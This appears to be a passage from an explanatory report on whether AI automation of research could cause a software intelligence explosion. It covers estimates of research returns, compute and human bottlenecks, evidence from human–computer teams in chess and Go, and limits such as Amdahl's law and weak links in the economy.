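In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) tried to estimate r for AI software. They asked what would happen if AI systems could do every part of AI research while the stock of computers stayed fixed. They defined software as everything except the hardware, including the model's design, training method and data. They counted software as doubling when the same computers could do twice as much useful thinking, by running either more instances or better ones.

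Since no such AI systems existed, they used the record of human research. Their best evidence came from a study of image-recognition programs by the research group Epoch AI. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train such a program to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch compared this with growth in the number of researchers, and its central estimate for r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for learning to play games from limited data and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

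Eth and Davidson then adjusted for what these figures leave out. Developers also improve models after training, for instance by giving them better tools, which might raise r by a factor of up to two. New abilities, as opposed to more efficient versions of old ones, might raise it by a similar factor. Their best guess was then about 1 to 4. However, all the historical progress happened while computing power was growing quickly, and researchers may have needed the extra power to find better software. To account for hardware staying fixed, they reduced their guess to between 0.5 and 2.

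The final range depends heavily on judgement, because each adjustment is large enough to move r across 1 and none is based on a direct measurement. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for image recognition, language models and learning by trial and error. Their ranges also fell on both sides of 1, and they warned that the available measures of research effort and results are very imperfect. A reader commenting on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a later forecast by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, complained that half the inputs to one estimate came from asking five laboratory employees to guess, and worried that the formal presentation would make such guesses look like evidence.

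Even a precise value of r would leave the speed of change uncertain, because the speed also depends on λ. Eth and Davidson ignored duplicated work in their illustration, which amounts to setting λ at 1. With r at 0.7, each doubling then takes 35 per cent longer than the last, instead of the 11 per cent in the table. But they started from a doubling time of one month, so AI software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year. They thought this might roughly match the recent yearly pace of AI progress from software and hardware together.

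### Whether thinking can replace computing power

The condition r > 1 assumes that more researchers can keep making progress on the same computers. But AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. A thousand new instances might each produce an idea and then have to wait for computers to test it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, split research effort into two inputs, computing power and labour, whether human or artificial. If the inputs are substitutes, good thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. An explosion then requires φ + λ > 1, as before. If they are complements, adding more of one helps little without more of the other, so a fixed stock of computers caps total research effort no matter how many AI instances are at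 work. An explosion then requires φ > 1.

With φ at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, an explosion is therefore possible if computing power and labour are substitutes. If they are complements, an explosion is impossible, and the AI workforce would eventually behave like the fixed-size workforce in the table. Whitfill and Wu thought a φ above 1 was implausible, because even a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion.

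To find out which situation applies, Whitfill and Wu compared spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024, so companies that treat computing power and researchers as substitutes should have shifted strongly towards computing power. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. This is the percentage change in the ratio of computing power to labour when their relative price changes by 1 per cent, and a value above 1 means that they are substitutes.

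They then tried measuring the input as the number of experiments near the size of the best models. This may be the relevant input because, as the best models grow, a realistic test of a new idea needs a larger model too. These experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, even as each unit of computing power became cheaper. With this change, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but the figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

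The data are not enough to show which of these results is right. They consist of 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and include estimates of pay from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research always used a third as much computing power as training the models. A later Epoch estimate suggests that training runs for released models took only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. An error in the ratio would not affect the results if it were the same for every company and year, but the results could be badly wrong if the ratio had changed over time.

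Eth and Davidson gave reasons to expect that AI researchers could find ways around a shortage of computing power. More efficient software lets the same computers run more experiments, and researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. The argument from efficiency is weaker in Whitfill and Wu's second model, because if developers use every gain to train more capable AI systems, the experiments needed to improve those systems grow as well. In that model, learning from small experiments also doesn't change the condition for an explosion unless AI systems keep getting better at it.

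Human labour could become a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI technology: a given amount of computing power can do more of the research that AI can already do, and a smaller share of tasks requires people. The tasks in its model are complements, so adding AI instances helps less and less while some tasks still require people. For example, if people must do a tenth of the work in every project, in sequence with the rest and at their usual speed, even infinitely fast AI systems can make the project only ten times faster. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which could also stop an intelligence explosion.

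### The feedback loop in 2026

By 2026, AI companies were using their models heavily in their own research, so economists could begin to ask how strong the feedback had become. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, looked for what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or computers.

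They broke the feedback loop into three links. Research effort makes AI software more efficient, more efficient software makes models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. The loop keeps accelerating if the product of the three elasticities exceeds 1.

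Cunningham and his coauthors took r, the elasticity for the link from effort to efficiency, to be about 1, because both the efficiency of AI software and the effort going into it had roughly tripled each year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. From the relationship between this score and the computing power used in training, they calculated that the loop would sustain itself if each additional point raised research effort by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make the company's research about 15 per cent more productive to meet this threshold.

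They had almost no direct evidence on this last link, so they made a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded, which is below the threshold of 15 per cent. To reach the threshold, the gain would have had to be about ninefold.

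Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from people judging their own productivity. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found a self-reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be only about 4 per cent per point. Also, when research needs computing power as well as engineers, it speeds up less than the engineers do.

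But these figures make the conclusion that the loop is too weak look more secure than it is. An average over 16 points hides any recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the gain would be about 19 per cent per point, above the threshold. The threshold also depends on how fast software is improving. The paper's calculation uses an estimate that software efficiency triples each year, but the paper also lists an estimate of tenfold a year for all sources of software progress together. Using that estimate in the same formula, with research effort still tripling, doubles r and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent. But one estimate for the initial training of the largest models is only 2.5-fold a year, which would raise the threshold to about 18 per cent.

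Other evidence from the companies shows that AI is contributing more to research, but not how much faster the research goes. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean more progress. It also compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for 2025 models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months. That suggests the tools are valuable, but it is also a large increase in research effort, and r depends on how much progress that effort produces.

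Forecasters disagree about what comes next, partly because they are forecasting different things. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines hardware and software, would triple by 2029, while the median forecaster with a strong track record gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast could come true without progress speeding up if each successor were harder to build than the last.

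The loop might also weaken as it runs. AI systems may quickly find the improvements that suit them and then struggle with the rest. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, the total would only halve. A run of such improvements would look like the start of an explosion and then stop. Progress may also depend on larger computers more than the usual calculations assume. Work by Hans Gundlach and others, which Cunningham and his coauthors discuss, found that software improvements had helped large models much more than small ones. If that is generally true of AI software, better ideas will bring limited gains until companies build larger computers.

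An explosion in AI research would not necessarily spread to other sciences. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve AI software from the broad ones useful in the rest of the economy. A computer can measure whether a new training method uses less computing power, so AI systems can try many methods and keep the best. They might improve just as quickly in mathematics or computational chemistry, where results are also easy to check, while research on slower and less orderly subjects continued at much the same pace.

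## What people added to stronger machines and learned from them (1997 onward)

A computer can easily check who has won a board game, and board games were among the first activities in which machines overtook the best people. The decades since provide evidence on two hopes. One is that people and machines together will do better than either alone (complementarity), so people stay useful beside a stronger machine. The other is that people can learn what the machine has found.

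### Human–computer teams in chess

In 1985, Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once and won every game. In 1997, as world champion, he lost a match to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer that evaluated 200 million positions a second. Computers seemed to be strong where people were weak, so Kasparov wondered how well the two would play as partners. In 1998, he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, each using a PC, in a format Kasparov called advanced chess. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov wrote in the *New York Review of Books* in 2010 that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Neither man played against a computer on its own, so the match couldn't show whether a person with a computer was stronger than the computer alone.

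The 2005 freestyle tournament on Playchess.com was a better test because contestants could use any combination of people and computers. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that two versions of Hydra, a specialised chess supercomputer, failed to reach the quarter-finals. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers and modest ratings of 1685 and 1398. In the final, they beat a team of strong players with computers by 2.5 to 1.5, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005).

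Kasparov concluded that the amateurs' skill at directing their computers had outweighed both the grandmasters' understanding of chess and the greater computing power of other contestants. A final decided by one point is weak evidence for such a general lesson. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a study by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan at the University at Buffalo, covers much more play. It compares about 850 performances by freestyle contestants between 2005 and 2008 with the same number by computers alone. Regan evaluated the moves with Stockfish 4, a chess program from 2013. Freestyle contestants took 85 of the top 100 places for choosing the same moves as Stockfish, but slightly fewer than half of the top places for smallest average error. The teams therefore played at least roughly as well as the machines, but only the first measure suggests that they played better.

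By 2007 a chess program could do well without human help. One running alone on 32 processors won the qualifying round of the sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament that year, as the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel reported in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*. It came sixth in the final, which a married couple working with computers won, according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007). The series ended in 2008, so it does not show when human help stopped improving the machines' play.

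Correspondence chess gives a rough idea of when people stopped adding much to the computers' play. Its players have days to think about each move, and most now use computers. If some players still added much more than others, they should win more games. But the share of draws in world championship finals rose from 75 per cent in the 25th, held around 2010, to 93 per cent in the 30th, held in the late 2010s, according to the CCLA, an American correspondence chess league. In the 32nd final, which began in 2020, only one of the 120 games remaining after setting aside a clerical error and one player's forfeits had a winner, The Spectator reported. The human contribution therefore seems to have faded mostly during the 2010s. However, good play by both sides may simply lead to a draw, in which case even a player who improved on the computer's advice would rarely win.

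Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) argues that the human partner usually contributed by deciding which program to trust when programs recommended different moves, not by adding chess judgement. That choice stopped mattering much as the programs became very strong. It began to matter again once some programs worked on quite different principles from others, but by then another program could make the choice.

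Chess programs have meanwhile become far stronger than people. In 2025, one beat Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, 14–2 in fast games that it started without one of its knights, according to The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025).

The pseudonymous writer Gwern predicted in 2018 that no useful combination of person and machine would last more than ten years before the person became a liability. avturchin (2018) shared the prediction on the forum LessWrong in *Gwern about centaurs*. A reader there objected that people can learn little about other work from games with few options and no hidden information. Gwern replied that, in that case, Kasparov and others should not have used chess to promote human–machine teams either. The objection weakens both sides' use of chess, so evidence from other kinds of work matters more.

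### When working together makes things worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, the researchers used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary.

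On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23).

Combining people with AI improved on people alone when people were the stronger partner (g = 0.46), but did worse than AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). One group of researchers ran the same experiment with different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI system 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI system 73 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine.

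This pattern partly fits the history of chess. In 2003, Kasparov drew both his matches against commercial programs, so the best people and machines were still fairly evenly matched when the first freestyle tournaments took place. But the two amateurs of 2005 were far weaker than their computers and still helped them. They may have succeeded because they did a separate job, deciding what the computers should examine more closely. In over 95 per cent of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's answer. Only three experiments assigned each part of the work beforehand to either the person or the machine. These combinations did slightly better than either the person or the machine alone, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

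The kind of task also mattered. Combinations lost performance when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27). They seemed to gain when people created something, such as a text or picture (g = 0.19), though there were too few of these results to rule out no effect. Research involves both kinds of task.

Most of the experiments used systems that only classified things or made predictions, because the search for papers ended about seven months after ChatGPT's release. A later trial with a language model, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024) by Ethan Goh and colleagues, found a similar problem. It gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored about 90 per cent, though the researchers ran that part of the test themselves and were experienced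 in writing instructions for it. Better training might help doctors get more from the model, but they would also have scored higher by accepting all its answers from that test.

### Learning from the machine

People who add nothing to a machine's performance may still learn from it. Go is well suited to studying this because professionals have recorded their games for decades and it is clear when a stronger machine arrived. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol.

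Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used another very strong program, KataGo, to estimate the chance of winning after each move and after the move KataGo would have chosen. They rated a move as better when the difference was smaller. To measure novelty, they found when each game first differed from every earlier game in their records.

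The quality of human Go moves had barely changed for 66 years. After 2016 it rose sharply, and players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier. Familiar moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points in the chance of winning, and new ones by about 1.1. These are gains per move, and each player makes about thirty of the first sixty moves, which the study covered. Before AlphaGo, a new move was on average 0.6 points worse than a familiar one. Afterwards the difference was only about 0.1, so players gave up much less by experimenting.

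Memorising the programs' moves cannot explain all of the professionals' improvement. When Shin and colleagues removed every human move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 per cent of the total, they found that the remaining moves had improved too. The improvement extended to moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game has reached a position not seen before in the records. Players also responded better when their opponents departed from the machine's recommended moves.

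The study does not prove that AI caused all of the change, since there was no comparison group of professionals without access to the new programs. But it's hard to think of another reason for such a sudden change after decades of stagnation. It is less clear how much the players understood. They could apply what they had learned to new positions, which suggests some understanding, but a player can develop better intuition without being able to explain it.

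Computers can also shorten training. Kasparov notes that Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster at 15 in 1958, a record that stood until 1991. By 2010, players had broken it another twenty times, and the youngest was 12. Kasparov credits game databases and strong programs, which let children practise against an excellent opponent at home. This partly answers the burden of knowledge, because newcomers may reach the frontier of a field sooner if machines speed up teaching as well as research. Chess has an advantage, though, because its board and pieces are the same as in 1958.

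### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked more directly for knowledge that a machine had and people lacked. They studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had taught itself chess without studying human games. *PNAS* published a later version of the study in 2025.

As AlphaZero evaluates a position, its network turns the board into long lists of numbers. The researchers looked for directions in the space of these numbers that distinguished the moves AlphaZero preferred from weaker alternatives. They called each direction a concept, such as a plan to improve one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. They kept only concepts that helped another AI system choose better moves. To test for novelty, they also tried to reproduce each concept by combining patterns from AlphaZero's own games and, separately,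 patterns from human games, and kept only the concepts that AlphaZero's patterns reproduced more accurately.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve chess puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The numbers of correct answers below were calculated from the published percentages.

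| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | After studying the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers to 24, out of 52. All four improved, but the fourth did so by only one puzzle. If each had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in sixteen. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so the second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned to expect strange answers. The experiment is good evidence that strong players can learn some of these ideas, but not of how much they can learn or how long they remember it.

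The players' comments are in some ways more informative than the scores. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then retreated it to the same square. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster explained that the advanced pawn gave White a target for an attack. This was understanding as well as imitation, because AlphaZero supplied only sequences of moves and the grandmaster worked out the reason from them.

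But the researchers had already removed concepts that were hard to teach to another AI system, and their method could find only concepts that corresponded to a single direction in the network. The grandmasters' progress is therefore weak evidence about whether people could learn the concepts that the researchers filtered out or never found. Even for the concepts that remained, the grandmasters missed more than half of the final puzzles.

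### AlphaFold and the difference between prediction and explanation

Chess players can usually discover why a move was good by playing out the alternatives. This is harder with proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, but measuring one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, another DeepMind program, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. In a 2020 competition, the organisers gave contestants the amino acid sequences of proteins whose measured shapes were not yet public. AlphaFold predicted most of the shapes nearly as accurately as laboratory measurements.

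AlphaFold learned from the shapes of well over 100,000 proteins, which experimenters had spent decades measuring. It also compares a protein's sequence with those of its relatives in other species. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close together in the folded protein, and this makes the shape easier to predict. AlphaFold outputs the positions of the atoms and estimates of how reliable those positions are, but it does not describe the order in which the parts fold or the forces that move them.

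A biologist can use a predicted protein shape to look for a drug, and can check the prediction by measuring the protein. The shape may also help biologists explain how the protein cuts another molecule or why a mutation stops it from working, even if the prediction leaves unexplained how the protein folds.

In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a particular time if the person does not then know everything about it that is relevant to whether its result is justified. Anyone with AlphaFold's weights can read each number, but nobody can use them to explain fully why the program predicts one shape rather than another. Humphreys called a process essentially opaque if human nature makes it impossible for people to know everything relevant about it. The experiment with grandmasters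 suggests that some opacity is only temporary, since four people learned a little of what had been hidden in AlphaZero.

Humphreys also distinguished science that people and machines do together from a scenario in which machines do all of it. As long as people take part, scientific methods have to suit human abilities to some extent. For example, somebody must be able to read the graph or remember the main terms of the equation. Fully automated science would not have that requirement. A theory could have a million terms if that made it easier for machines to use, and simplifying it for people would be an additional task.

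### Is relying on a machine any different?

Scientists already accept a great deal that they cannot check themselves. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig described a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom had all the skills needed to run the experiment and assess every part of the evidence. Hardwig argued that a person can have good reason to believe a result without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to believe that somebody else has that evidence. Otherwise, he thought, we would have to say that only the group knows the result, or that nobody does.

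This makes dependence on machines look less unusual. But in Hardwig's example, at least one author understands each part of the experiment, and a doubtful colleague can ask that person about it. There is no such person to ask why AlphaFold predicted a particular shape. A language model can answer questions about its work, but its explanation may not accurately describe how it reached the result.

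In other ways, a machine can deserve more trust than a colleague. Scientists can test AlphaFold on thousands of proteins and count its errors, which they could hardly do with a colleague. People come to trust thermometers in the same way, most of them without understanding the physics. But a good record only supports trust in similar cases. AlphaFold, for example, is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives. A second opinion from another instance of the same program is also less useful, because both instances have the same weaknesses, whereas colleagues trained in different laboratories may make different mistakes.

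Relying on a machine is therefore most reasonable where people can keep checking its answers against measurements. It is harder to justify in open-ended research, where the difficult part is often deciding what to measure and whether the answer matters.

### What people still did in AI research in 2026

By 2026, AI research itself had become a test of how well people and machines complement each other. OpenAI said on 6 September that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Fortune (2026) noted that the company judged this by its own metrics.

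OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps) for every day of human work. This figure measures how long the agents run, not how much they achieve. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly interprets it as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents rather than the number of researchers they could replace.

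Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI takes this as a sign that agents still need considerable steering. The figure is limited because it counts vital and minor corrections alike, and because researchers choose which tasks to give to agents. Agents also completed many such tasks without help. High-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. But some human roles were already shrinking. One team had stopped holding sessions to help researchers with technical problems because agents had become good at solving them.

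Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens without this steering. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The papers were not public, so the agents could not look up the findings. The agents had six days, $3,000 worth of access to the model and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agents' results as if for the conference.

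The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computer systems and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the original authors' own, then abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small and inadequate tests. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their budget for using the model unspent.

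The agents had the most trouble acting on criticism. Other AI systems reviewed their drafts and found many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents qualified their claims instead of starting again. The amateurs did roughly the opposite in 2005, when they noticed where their computers needed to look further and made them do so. A researcher who told the agent on the first day that its test was too small might have saved the project, though the experiment did not include such guidance.

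The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. They might also have preferred their own approaches. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the problem was not limited to one model, but Kirgis and colleagues still plan to test newer ones. They also point out that a system that could reliably judge research could be used to train agents to do better research. Human judgement of research might then stop being useful, as human choices between chess programs did. It's not clear that AI reviewers are good enough for this. They rejected every draft except some early ones that the most lenient reviewer recommended, and the experiment included no good papers to show whether the stricter reviewers would recognise one.

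### A role without understanding

People might keep a role even if machines became better at every part of research. The argument goes back to the economist David Ricardo, who explained in 1817 why two countries can gain from trade even if one makes everything more efficiently. The gain depends on comparative advantage, or how much other work each side gives up to do a task.

Suppose an AI instance can analyse 100 experiments or plan 10 in a day, while a person can analyse one or plan one. The instance is better at both tasks, but it could analyse 10 experiments in the time it takes to plan one. If the person plans one experiment instead, the instance can analyse 10 more, and the laboratory gives up only the one analysis the person would have done. The laboratory therefore gains by employing both.

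The argument assumes that AI labour is scarce. If an instance costs $50 a day to run, it can produce a plan for $5, and a laboratory that can easily start another instance has no reason to pay a person more than $5 for a plan. The role would still exist, but a scientist could not live on the pay. The argument has some force for now because computing power is scarce, and OpenAI describes it as one of the limits on its research.

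Ricardo's argument also assumes that the two sides can divide the work without interfering with each other. In many of the combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, people interfered by changing answers that the machine had got right. A person who makes the machine's work worse has no comparative advantage in checking it, however low their wage.

Even if both assumptions hold, people could have a role without understanding the results. A technician may have a comparative advantage in preparing samples for a machine whose theories nobody can follow. Cramton and Stephen won in 2005 although they understood chess far less well than the grandmasters they beat. After 2016, by contrast, professional Go players learned a great deal from programs that did not need their help. They had a strong reason to learn because they were competing with one another. A company that can sell a drug without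 knowing why it works has less reason to pay anyone to find out.

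## Steps in research that faster thinking does not shorten (2017 onward)

A company has to test a new drug on patients, usually for several years, before selling it. A researcher who thinks a hundred times faster can plan the trial in an afternoon, but the patients take just as long to recover or die. If much of science works like this, AI systems could reason far better than people and still speed up discovery only a little. Since 2017, economists have modeled this objection mathematically. Its strength varies between fields and depends on whether good researchers can find ways to avoid the wait.

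### The task that improves least

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones treated research as a set of tasks, each performed by a person or a machine. (Benjamin Jones studied the burden of knowledge, and Charles Jones proposed the growth equation.) They assumed that the tasks are complements, so doing more of one does little to make up for a shortage in another. A laboratory that can analyse a million blood samples a day gains almost nothing from doing so if it collects only ten.

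In 1967, the economist William Baumol had described a similar pattern in whole economies. As farms and factories became more productive, they shrank as a share of the economy, while activities that were slow to improve took up more of it. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", as Aghion and colleagues put it.

The outcome in their model depends on how far automation goes. If machines take over some research tasks and then stop, technology reaches a higher level but its long-run growth rate stays the same, provided that φ in Jones's equation is below 1. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth is permanently faster, because the same researchers concentrate on fewer tasks. For example, a hundred researchers sharing fifty tasks can put two people on each, but once machines do forty of those tasks, they can put ten people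 on each of the rest. If machines take over every task, growth accelerates without limit.

The argument therefore allows for very fast progress, but it implies that the last few human tasks matter more than all the ones automated earlier. It also assumes that a task goes faster when more people work on it. That is often true of writing software, but adding technicians doesn't make a mouse mature faster.

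### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made a simpler version of the argument in 1967. He pointed out that extra processors do little for a program if part of it has to run one step at a time. Engineers now write this as

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

Suppose thinking, including reading and writing, takes 80 per cent of the time in a research project, and AI makes it 100 times faster. The thinking then takes 0.8 per cent of the project's original time and the other work still takes 20 per cent, so the project takes 20.8 per cent of its original time and is about 4.8 times faster. Even if the thinking took no time at all, the project would be only 5 times faster.

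| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 17 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

If thinking takes up half the time people would need for a project, a system that thinks 100 times faster than people finishes only slightly sooner than one that thinks 10 times faster. If thinking takes up 99 per cent of that time, the faster system finishes more than five times as quickly as the slower one.

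### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure how much such bottlenecks, which they call weak links, matter in the US economy. The usual example of a weak link is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal had stiffened in the cold, although most of its other parts worked.

In their model, if machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share p of the economy, output rises by a factor of

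(1 / (1 − p))^(σ/(1−σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is 1/2, this is the same as the upper limit in Amdahl's law, so a p of 80 per cent gives a factor of 5. With a σ of 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the factor is only 2. With 0.75 it is 125. A good deal of the disagreement about AI and growth therefore comes down to a number that nobody can measure directly.

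Software makes up about 2 per cent of the US economy. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, unlimited free software would make the country less than 1 per cent richer. Jones and Tonetti put all mental work at a third of the economy, and making that unlimited and free would add about 19 per cent. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports Charles Jones's point that people now have about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet average US income still grows by about 2 per cent a year, as it has since 1870.

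Jones and Tonetti also simulated future economic growth. If automation continues in its historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than under constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In slides from a talk in May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) raises the growth figure for the fast case to 13 per cent.

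These figures rest on uncertain measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when machines had taken over each task, a step they call "heroic". When they halved the resulting rate of automation, their estimate of how much faster machines had improved than people fell almost to zero.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes a different objection, that the value of σ determines how much a remaining human task holds back the economy, but not how long only people will be able to do it. The writer expects robots to match a typical person at general labour by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. The date for robots is a guess that relies on AI's progress at computer tasks, which is weak evidence about physical work such as rewiring a house. But the logic is sound, and Jones and Tonetti's model also produces a growth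 explosion once machines can do everything. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another growth model in which an explosion is possible despite bottlenecks, if automation advances fast enough.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, replies that even with weak links, output can grow a lot before it reaches its limit. In the formula above, infinitely good machines for 95 per cent of the economy would multiply output by 3.6 if σ is 0.3, and by 20 if σ is 0.5.

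All of this concerns national income, which is only a rough guide to science. The objection about robots is also weaker in science, because a robot could replace the technician who feeds the cells but would still have to wait for them to grow.

### Waiting that money cannot shorten

Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that growing bacteria or other cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments take months or more, and human experiments often take years. Some of these times are close to fixed. A mouse gestates for about three weeks and takes roughly two months to mature, and the standard test of whether a drug causes cancer in rats lasts two years.

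Building instruments and collecting data can take years. CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and first switched it on in 2008. Since 1948, researchers have followed residents of Framingham, Massachusetts, to learn what leads to heart disease, and they could not know who would fall ill until it happened. Getting official permission also takes time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to review a standard application for a new drug in about a year. Even an economist who wants confidential census records has to apply for access first.

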